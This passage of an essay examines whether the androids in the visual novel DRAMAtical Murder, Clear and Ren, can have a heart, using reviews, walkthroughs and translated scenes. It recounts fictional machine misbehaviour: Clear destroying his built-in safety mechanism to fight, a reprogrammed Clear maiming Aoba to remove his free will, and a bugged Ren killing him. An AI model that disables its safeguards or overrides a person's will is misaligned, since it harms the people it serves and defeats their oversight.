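# DRAMAtical Murder and the question of whether an android can have a heart

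## What is DRAMAtical Murder, and what machines live in its world?

*DRAMAtical Murder* is a Japanese science fiction romance game for adults. Nitro+chiral, the boys' love (BL) label of the game company Nitroplus, released it for Windows PCs in March 2012. BL is a genre of fiction about romance between male characters. Yatta-Tachi's *DRAMAtical Murder Visual Novel Review (Spoiler‑Free)*, a review sponsored by the game's English publisher, credits Fuchii Kabura with the script and Honyalaya with the character designs. According to Chic Pixel's *DRAMAtical Murder Review* (2021), the game may well be the best-known BL game in Japan.

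The game is a visual novel, in which the player mostly reads an illustrated, voiced story and occasionally makes choices. The narrator is a young man named Aoba Seragaki, and the player's choices lead him towards one of several possible partners. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Bruno describes games of this kind as centred on intimate relationships with the characters, with few ways for the player to change the overall outcome.

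Two of Aoba's possible partners appear to be machines. Clear is an android who wants to become human, and Ren is Aoba's artificial companion. Both fall in love with him, which raises the question of whether a machine can have a heart, meaning the capacity to feel, care and choose. The everyday Japanese word *kokoro* covers both heart and mind, so a Japanese speaker can use it to ask about a machine's feelings and thoughts together. An English translator has to choose between "heart" and "mind", so "heart" in an English text may mean more than emotion.

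The story exists in several versions. The sequel disc *re:connect* came out in April 2013 and continues the endings of the first game. A twelve-episode television series ran from July to September 2014. That October, *re:code* came out on the PlayStation Vita for players aged 15 and over, with new scenes replacing the sexual ones. JAST published the 2012 game in English in April 2021, and *re:code* reached the Nintendo Switch in Japan in December 2025. Ignacchitti (2026) reports in *DRAMAtical Murder Re:code NITRO ARCHIVE Brings The BL Game's Expanded All-Ages Edition* that a PC version of *re:code* will go on sale on Steam on 25 December 2026. According to V (2026) in *Nitroplus BL visual novel DRAMAtical Murder re:code coming to Steam in Winter*, it will be the first official English edition of *re:code*.

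### The island and Toue's plan

The story takes place in the near future on Midorijima, a fictional island south of Japan. According to the publisher's description, reproduced in MobyGames' *DRAMAtical Murder*, the Toue Corporation took over the island, drove off most of the residents and built Platinum Jail, a resort for the rich. The people who refused to leave now live in the Old Residential District. AIPT's *Dramatical Murder review* describes enormous walls between the district and the resort. The locals also need the company's permission to leave the island. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling devices, the head of the company withholds that permission to punish them for their stubbornness.

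Aoba is 23 and lives in the Old Residential District with his grandmother, Tae. He works part-time at a junk shop called Heibon, which English versions translate as "Mediocrity" or "Hum-Drum". Many of the young men around him belong to gangs that fight over territory, and others play Rhyme, a virtual fighting game. Aoba wants a quiet life, and the plot begins when that life is disrupted.

Tatsuo Toue, the businessman who owns the island, plans to hypnotize its whole population, which he believes will serve the greater good. He uses the Alphas, androids that share Clear's face, to play what the story calls Dye Music, which brings listeners under control. The player sees the effects of brainwashing long before learning of the plan. A gang named Morphine brainwashes Aoba's friend Mizuki and the men he leads, and Mizuki then kidnaps Tae.

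Toue's plan may also explain the odd title. According to one TV Tropes entry, the "murder" is the brainwashing, because destroying a person's mind is the mental equivalent of killing them. This is one fan's reading, and another entry on the same wiki calls the title nonsensical. If it is right, losing one's will is a kind of death in the story. Humans on Midorijima can lose the capacity to choose, which is part of what "heart" means here, and the devices that take it from them are androids.

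### AllMates

Most machines on the island are simpler than the Alphas. An AllMate is a portable computer with an artificial personality, usually in the body of a pet. AIPT describes a wide range of models, including dogs, cats and birds. They help their owners with everyday tasks, and their owners can program their personalities. The reviewer compares them to a customizable Siri or Alexa with a body to suit its owner's taste.

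Owning an AllMate seems about as ordinary as owning a phone. Judging by the opening scenes that Yatta-Tachi describes, nearly everyone has one, including Aoba's boss at the junk shop, the gang leaders, and Yoshie, who runs a local delivery office.

The machines have quite different personalities. Ren, an older model, looks like a small dark blue Spitz and speaks patiently and practically in a very deep voice. Beni, a red sparrow, is as quick to flare up as its owner, Aoba's childhood friend Koujaku. Mink, who leads a gang of former prisoners, says little, and so does his cockatoo. Yoshie dotes on Aoba, and her AllMate, Clara, is so taken with Ren that he and Aoba try to get away from the pair as fast as they can. According to Fandom, another fan wiki, the young hacker Noiz's AllMate, Usagimodoki, shows little personality beyond calling out its actions when it receives an order, although it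 takes fright when someone catches it eavesdropping.

Many of these AllMates resemble their owners, as one would expect if owners set their personalities, so a hot temper or a crush is poor evidence of a heart. Clara's fondness for Ren could be a setting that Yoshie chose, or an imitation of how Yoshie behaves around Aoba. The resemblance doesn't prove that AllMates feel nothing, either, because a personality that somebody else selected might still come with feelings, much as a child's inherited temperament does. Evidence that a machine in this story has a heart would have to be behaviour that neither the settings nor the owner's example would explain. Ren is the hardest case to judge by this test, because he turns out to be more than an AllMate.

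### Rhyme

Rhyme is a game that people play through their AllMates, and anyone with one can take part. Players and spectators spread out through the city and wait for Usui, a referee with a woman's body and a man's voice, who appears at random and declares a match open. The fight then takes place in virtual reality, where everyone present can see it.

In Rhyme, the player orders an AllMate to attack or defend, and the AllMate does the fighting. Defending reduces the damage from an opponent's attack but usually doesn't cancel it. Some AllMates change shape to fight. Ren becomes a tall young man and an excellent fighter, according to Fandom's *DRAMAtical Murder*. The player is not supposed to feel any pain. Usui's job is to enforce the rules and limit the harm to players, which she began doing only after Rhyme became popular.

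Usui is a kind of puppet that looks like part of the software. Sei, Aoba's twin brother and Toue's captive, controls her from a distance.

Recently, some players have found a way to force others into "drive-by" matches, which Usui, the referee, has not opened. Injuries in these matches carry over to the player's real body. Early in the story, a stranger wearing a rabbit's head, who later proves to be Noiz, drags Aoba and Ren into one, and Aoba feels every blow. He and Ren take considerable damage until a second, violent personality surfaces in Aoba and gives Ren the instructions that win the fight.

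In an ordinary match, the human makes the decisions in safety while the machine gets hit. A drive-by removes that protection, because whatever the mind goes through, the body suffers too. Aoba's own power works on the same principle.

### Scrap

Scrap is Aoba's ability to enter another person's mind through his voice, and to change or destroy it. He uses a mild form of it at work without understanding what it is. When he lowers his voice to a certain tone on the phone, customers buy the shop's goods and call again to hear him. To use the full power, Aoba touches the other person, looks into their eyes, and enters their mind, which he experiences as a place, often a disturbing one. This is dangerous. When he tries to free Mizuki from the brainwashing, he fails, and Mizuki falls into a coma.

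Yatta-Tachi opens its review with a quoted line about what a visitor meets there: "their defenseless self, stripped of the armor of their flesh." The line treats the body as a covering for the self. If that is what a person is, it should matter little whether the covering is flesh or metal, and an android with a self inside would be at no disadvantage. But the image assumes there is a self inside, so it can't be used to show that an android has one.

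Scrap also makes Aoba uncomfortably similar to Toue, the man he is fighting, because both alter minds with sound. TV Tropes lists Aoba's rescues under "Brainwashing for the Greater Good" and treats Toue as the villain's version of the same thing. Aoba enters one mind at a time, usually because its owner is about to lose control, whereas Toue wants to alter everyone's mind permanently. But Aoba does not always wait for permission, and the story treats human minds throughout as things an outsider can open, repair and break, which is how people more often think of computers.

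### How the routes work

The first half of the game is much the same for every player, but at set points the text stops and the player picks between options. Each choice gives a point to Koujaku, Noiz, Clear or Mink, and small coloured dots in a corner of the menu show the score. The man with the most points becomes the love interest, and the story moves onto his route, the branch centred on him. Four more choices on that route decide whether the ending is good or bad.

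According to AIPT, Ren's route opens only after the player has reached the good endings of the other four routes. The title screen tracks this progress, according to TV Tropes. It first shows small figures of Aoba and Ren walking together, and each good ending adds one of the other four men. Ren disappears once all four have joined, then returns when the player completes his route. Chic Pixel complains that the first four routes break off abruptly and leave the most important questions for the end of Ren's, where the answers are rushed.

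Ren's route comes with one more, which has only a bad ending and centres on two of the villains. Noiz has two bad endings where the others have one. That makes twelve endings in the 2012 game, which agrees with AIPT's remark that seeing everything takes twelve playings. (*Re:code* adds a route for Mizuki.)

The endings contradict one another, so a statement about what a character feels or becomes is true only for a particular route and ending. Once the player chooses one of the first four men, the others nearly vanish from the story and their troubles go unresolved. The television series, which could not offer choices, follows the outline of Ren's route, fits the other men's stories into it, and gives them all happy endings.

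In the routes of the three human love interests, the crisis comes when Aoba uses Scrap on the man he loves. The player's choices inside that man's mind decide how the story ends:

- Koujaku has tattoos that feed his anger, and in his route he begins to lose his reason to them. If Aoba fails, the tattoos take over his mind completely.
- Noiz was born unable to feel pain, and he fights in Rhyme because even simulated pain is better than none. In his route Toue's side hypnotises him with Dye Music and sends him to defeat Aoba. Aoba then sees Noiz's memories as a visual novel with the wrong colours and garbled text, which some players took for a fault in their own computers. Some of the correct answers to Noiz closely resemble wrong ones, and a single mistake leads to a bad ending.
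- Mink's mind consists of memories, and the people in them are in danger. Aoba must not save anyone. The events have already happened, and if he changes them he alters far more of Mink than he intends.

Rescuing the people in Mink's memories is kind, but it is the wrong choice because it treats his past as something that still needs fixing. Noiz's case also helps clarify what "heart" means. He is human and lacks much of ordinary bodily sensation, yet he can still come to love Aoba. It is therefore not obvious that a machine would need a working sense of pain to have a heart.

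Unlike the other three routes, Clear's leads to a good ending only if the player keeps Aoba from using Scrap to control him.

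## How does Clear come to have a heart?

Clear enters the story because he hears Aoba's voice during the drive-by match with Noiz and sets off across the rooftops to find its owner. According to Blerdy Otome's *DRAMAtical Murder Clear Route Review*, he is so excited when he reaches the junk shop that he falls off the roof. He gets up, calls Aoba "Master" and wanders away without explaining himself.

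Clear wears a gas mask and carries an umbrella in all weathers. He is cheerful, very polite and hard to take seriously. In his sleep he says the Japanese word for snoring instead of actually snoring, a joke that most translators lose by turning the word into a sound effect. Blerdy Otome attributes his oddities to a sheltered life in which he learned about the world from his late grandfather or from books and other media. The snoring joke also suggests that he learned about sleep from a description.

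One night Aoba hears singing outside his room and finds Clear on the roof. Aoba praises the tune, called the Jellyfish Song, and Clear promises to follow him anywhere and protect him with his life. According to TV Tropes, players of the game never hear the words because a soft chorus plays whenever Clear sings.

In the television series, Clear calls Aoba "Master" because Aoba's voice resembles Toue's. If the same is true in the game, Clear's devotion begins as something close to a fault, because a machine built to serve Toue is answering to someone else.

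### The face under the mask

On Clear's route, he and Aoba enter Platinum Jail and move into lodgings there. Much of what follows is slapstick, until local thugs attack them and one throws acid at Clear. He walks away as if nothing had happened, according to Pollygon's *DRAMatical Murder Review* (2024), a player's account of all the routes. Aoba insists on checking him for burns.

Clear is terrified of taking his mask off. His grandfather told him never to show anyone his face because he was different from other people, and Clear has concluded that he is deformed. Aoba sees a normal face and tells him so, and they trace each other's features in silence.

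The grandfather made the rule because all the androids in Clear's series have the same face, so anyone who had seen another of them could have recognised him. The grandfather was therefore right that Clear was different, but Clear misunderstood how. Clear's shame came from his own wrong guess about a rule that was never explained to him, and probably no programmer or parent wanted him to feel it.

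After this he clowns less and asks more questions, many of them about life and death. In the series he wants to know why people live as they do when they are bound to die. Aoba replies that they want to be happy and to leave some proof that they existed. TV Tropes praises the equivalent talk in the game because Aoba offers several views, suggests why people might hold each of them, and never talks down to him. Around this time Aoba begins to suspect that Clear isn't entirely human. (The way he asks about "humans" can't have helped.)

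### Toue's prototype

Toue sends two men with Clear's face, called Alphas. Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan wiki, describes them as upgraded models from Clear's own series, slightly better than him in a fight and in theory his younger brothers. They try to control Aoba with Dye Music, and Clear stops them. When they injure his arm, it throws sparks, and Aoba sees that Clear is a machine.

The Alphas cannot understand why Clear follows Aoba or wants to become human, and they mock him as a reject. He considers himself different from them, an individual with a mind and a soul. Since all three have the same face and the same maker, the difference he sees must lie in his history or his choices.

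Clear dies because he resists. In the series, a safety mechanism prevents him from attacking other androids of his kind, and his circuits burn out when he tries. Pollygon gives a similar account of the game, in which Clear starts to fall apart because he has broken a rule built into the androids and his body can no longer heal itself.

Clear then tells Aoba where he came from. Toue built him as the prototype of the androids that were to hypnotise the island. The man he calls grandfather was one of Toue's researchers, and accounts differ on how Clear came to live with him. Blerdy Otome writes that the researcher stole the prototype and went into hiding. Pollygon writes that Clear was considered defective and that the researcher assigned to him took him away. In the series, the man in charge of scrapping Clear saved him instead. These versions can all be true, because a researcher who takes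 home a machine he was ordered to destroy has both rescued and stolen it.

Both reviewers agree that Clear's grandfather, a researcher, reprogrammed him before raising him as a son, but none of the accounts describes what he changed. Clear's gentleness could therefore come from the new program or from his childhood. If his grandfather only removed Toue's commands, Clear learned to be kind much as a child does. If his grandfather programmed the kindness, it resembles the personality that an owner picks for an AllMate.

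The origin of the Jellyfish Song bears on the same problem. Blerdy Otome reports that the grandfather taught it to Clear. But in *DRAMAtical Murder re:code*, a fan translation of new scenes from the 2014 version, Clear remembers creating the song himself and wanting his grandfather to hear it. The television series also makes him its composer. The translation is a safer source than a reviewer's summary because it renders the script line by line, but *re:code* and the series both date from 2014, and the original game may differ. If Clear did write the song, he did so to please someone he loved, and Toue had no use for it.

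Before the pair leave for the Oval Tower, Toue's base, Clear confesses his love to Aoba and kisses him. He also stops calling Aoba "Master" and uses his name instead.

### The choice that is no choice

At the crisis of the route, Aoba uses Scrap on Clear, and two answers appear on the screen. *DRAMAtical Murder (+Re:Code)*, a walkthrough on the Fuwanovel forum, says that picking either one leads to the bad ending. To reach the good ending, the player must leave both alone and wait until the glass on the options cracks. AIPT probably means this choice when it mentions a "false choice" in the second half of the game, though it doesn't name the route.

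Nothing else on the route affects which ending follows, but the three earlier choices point in the same direction. On the walkthrough's path to the good ending, Aoba listens to Clear instead of telling him off, asks whether he is afraid instead of telling him he is thinking too hard, and looks at him from a distance instead of grabbing him. An attentive player might notice that Clear does best when Aoba holds back.

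Waiting is still hard to think of, because visual novel players are used to answering whenever options appear. Here, any answer makes Aoba use his power to direct Clear's mind. The puzzle's form suits Clear better than it would suit Koujaku or Noiz. Toue built Clear to serve him, the grandfather rewrote him, and Aoba's voice made him a follower before they had properly met. If Aoba now used that voice to decide what Clear should do, even for his own good, Clear would be taking orders again, whereas by keeping silent Aoba treats him as someone whose decision counts.

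The series makes it clearer that, by respecting Clear's will, Aoba is letting him do something that will probably kill him. Clear stabs himself in the head to destroy the safety mechanism so that he can fight the Alphas. Aoba is horrified and enters Clear's mind with Scrap, but then withdraws and lets him go on.

This may not be respect. Most people would restrain a friend who was hurting himself, and Clear is more likely than most to be mistaken about what he wants. He was made to serve, and he promised to guard his "Master" with his life before he knew him, so his sacrifice could still be obedience. But by this point he has stopped using that title, and he is breaking his maker's most basic rule. Interfering ends badly in the game, which shows the player what the writers think but gives no reason to agree with them.

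In the bad ending, Clear's song fails against the Alphas, and Toue captures Clear and Aoba. He experiments on Aoba and has Clear repaired and reprogrammed. Clear is still devoted to Aoba, but he now shows it by controlling him completely, and he maims Aoba to take away his free will. According to TV Tropes, Aoba gives up and accepts life as a doll if that will make Clear happy.

Aoba overrode Clear's will to help him, and in the ending Clear overrides Aoba's, far more brutally, out of what he still takes for love. He is still attached to Aoba but no longer cares what Aoba wants. Pollygon felt that this was no longer the same Clear. But Toue reprogrammed Clear just as the grandfather had, though for a worse purpose, so the kind Clear was also a product of reprogramming.

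A video episode released with the television series' discs in December 2014 dramatises the game's bad endings. Loo (2014), in *Dramatical Murder's Unaired OVA Episode Previewed in Video*, quotes the opening of its trailer, in which Aoba's second personality says that the human heart decides what is right and wrong. He then asks, "But what exactly is this thing called the heart?" and suggests that it may be light for some people and darkness for others. By that definition, the reprogrammed Clear could still have a heart, although it would be a dark one.

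### The song and the farewell

If the player makes no choice, Clear defeats the Alphas, androids built to control people by sound, by singing the Jellyfish Song, a lullaby he used to sing to his grandfather. Blerdy Otome writes that the song destroys them. According to Moegirlpedia, it cancels out Dye Music and, at full power, only puts the Alphas out of action for a time.

The effort leaves Clear dying, and he spends his last minutes with Aoba. In the 2012 game his dying wish leads to a sex scene, which Blerdy Otome calls the saddest the reviewer had ever seen. *Re:code* replaces it with an embrace and a long farewell.

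In this version Clear asks to touch Aoba, and his skin comes away in pieces wherever they touch, exposing the machinery of his hand. Aoba wants to stop, but Clear firmly refuses. Aoba reflects that he can't both save Clear and grant his wish, though he wants to do both. He faced a similar problem when he used Scrap, and he lets Clear decide, as he did then.

When Clear can no longer stand, he asks Aoba to hold him. The embrace reminds him of when he first sang the Jellyfish Song and his grandfather clapped, praised him and hugged him. The hug felt like being wrapped in a big warm towel. His grandfather was smiling, but Clear sensed sorrow in his face and did not understand it until now. Thinking back, Clear decides he may have been feeling "how happiness is supposed to feel", and he regrets that he never said thank you.

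Aoba's embrace makes Clear happy too, but this time his chest aches. He badly wants to hug Aoba back, but his body is too damaged.

This is Clear's most careful account of his inner life in these scenes. Years ago he had a feeling he could not name, and he recognises it only when he can compare it with a second one. If he is right, he could already be happy as the grandfather's child, so that capacity did not come from Aoba. With Aoba he gains the wish to give something back and enough understanding to say what the earlier feeling was.

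A sceptic could reply that Clear is applying a word to a memory, much as he applies the word "snore" to sleep. A moment later he even asks whether "It's fine even if I die" would be an appropriate thing to say now. But people also learn the names of their feelings from others, often late. Aoba has no doubts and, according to TV Tropes, tells the dying Clear that he is the most human person Aoba has ever known.

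### Which of them will be left alone

Clear shuts down, and Aoba carries the body back to the Old Residential District and vows to repair it. The repair at least partly succeeds, and the two are reunited by the end of the route. *Re:connect* then deals with a problem that remains after the happy ending, which is that Aoba will age and die while Clear, as an android, may not. Both say openly that Clear will one day be alone.

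A later drama CD complicates this. Some of Clear's systems never fully recovered, so he may die before Aoba. He could break down again, or he could restart without his memories, in which case his body would keep working but he would not know who Aoba was. Clear once had to ask Aoba what people do about the fact that they will die, and now the two have to work out an answer together. They promise to make the best of the time they have and then to "rest together", which is troubling because it commits whichever of them survives the other to ending his own life.

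According to Moegirlpedia, Clear was repaired with parts from the wreck of an Alpha, but he refused to have anything in his brain replaced, even though it had suffered the worst damage. Later, as his condition declined, he chose to move his whole nervous system into an Alpha's body. He seems to care little whose body he has, as long as he keeps his own brain and memories. That would also explain why he never came to believe he was one of the Alphas, even though he shares their face.

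### The television version

Episode 9 of the television series, broadcast on 31 August 2014, covers nearly all of this in about twenty minutes, including the acid, the unmasking, Clear's attack on the Alphas, the song and his death. Before he attacks the Alphas, Clear tells them that he enjoys having emotions. As he dies, he tells Aoba that he has become human because loving Aoba gave him a heart.

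That is a simpler claim than the one in the *re:code* farewell, which traces Clear's happiness back to his childhood. In the simpler version, Aoba gives Clear his heart at a particular point. The episode fits this version rather badly, because it includes a montage of Clear's early years with his grandfather, and a machine with no heart would hardly have been so afraid that Aoba would hate his face.

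In *DRAMAtical Murder Episode 9*, her review for Anime News Network, Gabriella Ekens judged the episode the best so far, though she would not call it good, and gave it a C+. She thought Clear's story worked better than Koujaku's or Noiz's because viewers had already seen him talk with Aoba in earlier episodes and grown curious about him. She also praised Masatomo Nakazawa's vocal performance for its mixture of vulnerability, innocence and happiness. She correctly suspected that Clear's death was a fake-out. Noiz repairs him in the next episode, and in the one after that Clear helps rescue Aoba.

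In the same episode, Clear asks Ren, the other machine in Aoba's life, why he doesn't call Aoba "Master", given that Ren is only an AllMate. Ren replies that he is just doing what Aoba wants.

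## Is Ren an artificial mind, and what is Aoba attached to?

Ren's answer to Clear sounds like that of a well-behaved AllMate, and for most of the game Aoba has no reason to think Ren is anything else. Ren is an old model that needs regular servicing, which Aoba provides. Blerdy Otome's review of Ren's route describes him as Aoba's voice of reason in every branch of the story. He is calm and mature, but he takes informal expressions literally. He becomes emotional only when Aoba is in trouble.

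Aoba thinks of Ren as a brother. They bump foreheads for luck, according to TV Tropes, and Aoba hugs him when he needs comfort. Ren has no human form outside Rhyme, so Aoba has grown fond of him as a small dog.

### The quarrel over attachment

Noiz and Mink both tell Aoba that his attachment to Ren is unhealthy, and they treat their own AllMates accordingly. Noiz sees his as a machine that carries out orders. Its name, Usagimodoki, means "pseudo-rabbit", which is closer to a label than a name. Mink hasn't named his cockatoo and calls it "hey", "you" and "bird". In Fandom's account of Mink's route, Aoba asks the bird what it is called, and it replies that a name isn't very important.

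The disagreement becomes serious when Mink throws Aoba a USB stick and orders him to install its program in Ren. Aoba doesn't know what the program might do, and he objects that Ren isn't a product he can easily replace. Pollygon recalls that this made Mink angry. Ren ends the argument by accepting the risk, because he believes Aoba could repair him, as he has before, and because Mink's plan will probably work. Aoba installs the program, finds no fault, and falls asleep holding Ren and silently apologising to him. He later has to use the program against guard-dog AllMates in Toue's tower.

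Mink has a point, since the program does help them and people can love things that feel nothing, such as a childhood home. Aoba's refusal shows how much Ren matters to him, but it is no evidence of what Ren feels. Ren's consent is weak evidence too, because a helpful AllMate would presumably agree to whatever helped. But Aoba is right that he couldn't easily replace Ren. Another AllMate of the same model would have no memory of their years together, and that would be a loss even if Ren were only software.

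Mink's attitude looks too simple given how his own AllMate behaves. Near the end of his route, his motorcycle won't start, so he moves the AI chip from his AllMate, a cockatoo, into it. The motorcycle helps his men fight the police, carries Aoba out of the tower, and then races back inside while the building is falling. Aoba eventually finds Mink alive in another country, with a bird beside him. Either Mink had ordered the AllMate to come back for him, or it went back out of loyalty, even though he had never bothered to name it.

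Mink's and Noiz's AllMates both get names in later instalments. Mink eventually names his "Huracan", which English-speaking fans also spell in other ways. On a drama CD, Aoba suggests "Midori" for Noiz's rabbit, which accepts the name happily even though Noiz doesn't much care. The rabbit can't have copied that happiness from Noiz, but an excitable personality setting might explain it.

### A fault that brings back the past

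A drive-by match in Noiz's route leaves Ren with a bug, which Noiz finds and removes before it does any harm. The television series expands the scene. Aoba catches Noiz tinkering with Ren at night and snatches Ren away, making Noiz cut himself with a screwdriver. Ren later explains that Noiz was only removing a worm, a kind of malicious program.

In Ren's route the same thing happens, but Noiz isn't there to help and the bug stays. Ren becomes moody and distant. He snaps at Aoba, runs away, and begins to doubt their bond. Blerdy Otome found it sad to watch Ren push Aoba away without a real explanation and compared the change to puberty. The reviewer also thought a general attack on AllMates was a poor way to cause it, and would have preferred Toue to target Ren directly. As the bug corrupts Ren's mind, he regains lost memories.

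The player has already seen Noiz fix this fault, and was probably glad of it, but now learns that the repair also kept Ren from finding out who he was. Noiz could hardly have known, because a machine recovering its memories may look exactly like one breaking down, and Ren is doing both. In the series, the worm is destroying Ren by the time he remembers everything. In Noiz's route, Ren stays healthy and never finds out, and it isn't obvious that Noiz has wronged him.

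Blerdy Otome reads the bug as drawing out emotions Ren already had, though a sceptic could say that the bug also produced them. The series supports Blerdy Otome's reading, because Ren says that he suffered during his years as an AllMate, feeling inferior and fearing that Aoba would abandon him for being an old model. His mind is damaged when he describes this past, so his testimony isn't ideal, but it fits the earlier scenes in which he lost his calm when Aoba was in danger.

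### The quiz inside Aoba's mind

To reach Ren, Aoba uses Scrap on himself. He finds his memories playing on screens, and Ren attacks him in human form. The player then has to answer questions about Ren. If too many answers are wrong, Scrap fails and Ren loses his reason, decides to "become one with Aoba", and kills and eats him. As Aoba dies, he apologises to Ren.

Clear's route rewards a player who gives no answer, but silence would not help here. The questions are a fair test of the attachment that Noiz and Mink criticised, because they show whether Aoba knows Ren as an individual or is just used to having him around. Pollygon found the quiz one of the most moving parts of the route, because it comes as Aoba sees that Ren has been protecting him all along.

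In the series, Ren then describes himself as Aoba's "restraint", a part of Aoba's mind that existed to watch over his "desire", the violent second personality. When Aoba was a teenager, that personality took control and became a well-known Rhyme player under the name Sly Blue. Ren could no longer influence Aoba from within. When Aoba came across the dog-shaped AllMate, Ren transferred himself into it because a body would let him influence Aoba more easily.

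Ren forgot this because of Virus and Trip, two acquaintances of Aoba's who secretly lead the gang Morphine. When they tampered with Aoba's memory of his Rhyme days, Ren lost the memory of his purpose. From then on he believed he was an ordinary AllMate.

All of this happened before the story branches, so it should be true in every route, including the ones where Ren never learns of it. It also gives a second meaning to his remark that he is only doing what Aoba wants. He meant he was a good AllMate, but he had once been one of the forces that decided what Aoba did.

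### A human mind in a machine

Until his origin is revealed, Ren looks like the best evidence that an AllMate can love someone. After that, we can learn very little from him about the others. Only Usui, the referee of Rhyme, is also known to have part of a person inside her. In the series she is Toue's AllMate, and he made her with part of the consciousness of Sei, Aoba's twin. The writers may have wanted a machine to fall in love, then lost their nerve and put a human mind inside it to make the love believable.

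But Toue created Aoba and Sei to study their powers, and the series calls them designer babies. They were born joined by the hair, and Aoba seemed dead until they were separated. Ren's mind came from Aoba, who is human but was made for research. Toue was also responsible for Clear, so Aoba and the two machines who love him all trace back to the same man's experiments.

Even after the revelation, the story shows that an AllMate can house a mind with feelings, because Ren thought, worried and cared for Aoba for years while living in an AllMate's body. His case doesn't show whether such a mind could develop in a machine by itself. Only Clear's case bears on that question, because he has no human mind inside him.

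The AllMate may have had a programmed personality before Ren. If so, Ren may have replaced it or mixed with it, and some of his calm, literal manner may have belonged to the machine.

### Part of Aoba, and no longer Aoba

In *DRAMAtical Murder Episode 12*, Ekens describes Ren as an aspect of Aoba's personality that "grew into a separate person". If that is right, he began as part of a human mind but became Ren by living as a machine. The best support for this reading is a conversation on a beach inside Aoba's mind, the longest scene added for the 2014 version.

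In *DRAMAtical Murder re:code*, Aoba remarks that Ren is him and that the beach is in his own head, then adds, "But, you're no longer me." Ren kisses him and licks his lips, which reminds Aoba of the dog. Ren, a little troubled, blames his many years as one. Aoba is delighted, because the habit proves to him that this unfamiliar man is the Ren he knows.

Ren then warns him that if he stopped holding back, he would probably eat Aoba up. Aoba asks whether he means real hunger or strong affection. Ren thinks hard and decides that he most likely means affection. Aoba explains that people do talk about liking someone that much, and Ren carefully repeats the phrase.

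The comic exchange is good evidence that Ren and Aoba have separated. If Ren were still just a part of Aoba's mind, he would probably know an expression that Aoba knows, but he has to work it out as he did when he was an AllMate. His old fear of becoming outdated also suggests a separation, since a part of a human mind would have no reason to worry about newer models unless it had lived as a product. Ren, who existed as the part of Aoba that restrained desire, also now has a desire of his own that he struggles to control.

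In the bad ending, Ren acts on the same urge literally. He wants to become one with Aoba, which would undo the separation that let him love Aoba as another person. On the beach, he wants Aoba just as badly but still asks whether Aoba minds.

Aoba also feels an emotion that seems to come from Ren, warm and gentle but strong enough to hurt his chest. If he is right about its source, he can feel Ren's love directly, which is better evidence than most people ever have of anyone's love. But he suspects that he can feel Ren's emotions because he and Ren were once one, which weakens the evidence, since he might be feeling part of himself. He also wonders whether Ren can feel his emotions in return, and hopes that their feelings match. He would have less reason to wonder if he were sure that he and Ren were a single mind.

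On a less romantic reading, Ren's love could just be a continuation of his original job, which was to watch over Aoba. When Aoba cries, Ren promises that he will always look after him. Aoba, in loving Ren, could also be loving himself, and Noiz and Mink, who thought he was too attached to a machine, could now object that he is too attached to his own reflection. Yet on the beach Ren also lists Aoba's faults, including that he overthinks things and can't refuse anyone who asks for help, and Aoba laughs and says that Ren knows him better than he knows himself. Ren is more than a reflection, because he has spent years beside Aoba, watching him from the outside.

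Aoba expects Ren to go back to being an AllMate when they wake. They will still have each other, but they won't be able to embrace as humans do, and Aoba cries over this while calling his wish to do so selfish. Ren gave him enough companionship as a dog, but Aoba now also wants a human embrace, which the dog's body can't give him.

### Sei's body

In the series, Aoba and Ren defeat Toue and Usui in a Rhyme match, and Sei uses the last of his strength to wreck Toue's plan. Everyone escapes from the tower, but the return to reality is worse than Aoba expected because Ren's mind has gone from the dog. A year later, a message leads Aoba to a hospital, where he finds Ren awake in Sei's body.

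According to TV Tropes, Aoba thinks he is looking at his brother Sei in the game until the man licks his cheek, as only Ren has ever done. Ren now has Sei's face, and his mind began as Aoba's, but Aoba recognises him by a habit he learned as a robot dog.

Several reviewers could not accept the romance. Blerdy Otome enjoyed Aoba and Ren's bond but found the love story forced, because Aoba had kept Ren as a pet for about ten years. The reviewer would have removed the romance and let Aoba face Toue without a partner. Pollygon also thought the route would work without romance, partly because Ren is a dog for about nine-tenths of it. Ren turns out never to have been an ordinary pet, but this doesn't fully answer the reviewers, since Aoba didn't know it while they lived together. Still, they object to the kind of love. Ren could have a heart and love Aoba as family, and only the kissing in the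 beach scene would need to change.

Ekens instead complained that the series had hidden Ren's human form since the first episode. When it reappeared in the last episode, she could not connect the fluffy dog with a man who seemed new to her. She gave that episode a C and asked, only half joking, whether it is incest to date a part of yourself, or to date that part once it occupies your twin's body.

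The twin's body is the harder problem because it belonged to someone. Toue had experimented on Sei for years, and Sei was close to death and wanted Aoba to end his life. Pollygon understood the ending as Sei giving Ren his body, though Sei saw no future for himself. After the good ending's credits, the princess from *Silent Oath*, the old-fashioned game Sei had sent Aoba, changes into Sei and waves goodbye.

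## Are the story's reasons for giving a machine a heart good ones?

Ren's mind began as part of a human one, so the case for a machine with a heart depends on Clear. The writers suggest four reasons to think he has a heart: he describes his feelings, he understands death, he gives up his life to stop the plan Toue built him for, and Aoba recognises him as human. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, but all four are open to the objection that somebody may have programmed Clear to love.

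### What Clear says he feels

Clear tells Aoba that he is happy, that his chest aches and that he loves him. Most people would believe a friend who said this. Clear has no obvious reason to lie, but a machine could talk about feelings it doesn't have without meaning to deceive anyone.

Chatbots have made this problem familiar. A chatbot's language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, in which people often say they are happy, hurt or in love, so it can write a tender message whether or not it feels anything. Readers add to the impression that it does. *Programmed Pain* (Sexton, 2025), a dissertation on robots in fiction, examines how people transfer their own anxieties onto language models and credit them with an "assumed knowingness". Affectionate speech alone is weak evidence of feeling, because a machine would be likely to produce it whether or not it felt love.

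Clear learned about people partly from books, so a sceptic could say that his declarations came from books too. But they are somewhat less polished than one would expect from an imitation. As he dies, he struggles to work out how Aoba's embrace differs from his grandfather's, when a stock declaration of love would have been easier. This is weak evidence at best that he has a heart, since a good imitator could copy the struggle too.

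The 2014 version offers better evidence, of a kind nobody has about a real machine. Its "touch gallery" contains extra lines, which the translator of *DRAMAtical Murder re:code* takes to be the characters' inner thoughts. In Clear's, Aoba tells him that there is nothing weird about him, and Clear thinks that his Master's words relieve him and give him "an unbelievable feeling". Aoba narrates the game, so the player otherwise knows only what Aoba sees and hears of Clear. Clear never speaks this thought, so it can't be an attempt to please anyone, and it nearly settles that the writers meant him to have feelings. But Aoba can't hear it, so he has to judge Clear by what Clear says and does, as people judge one another.

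### Death and disobedience

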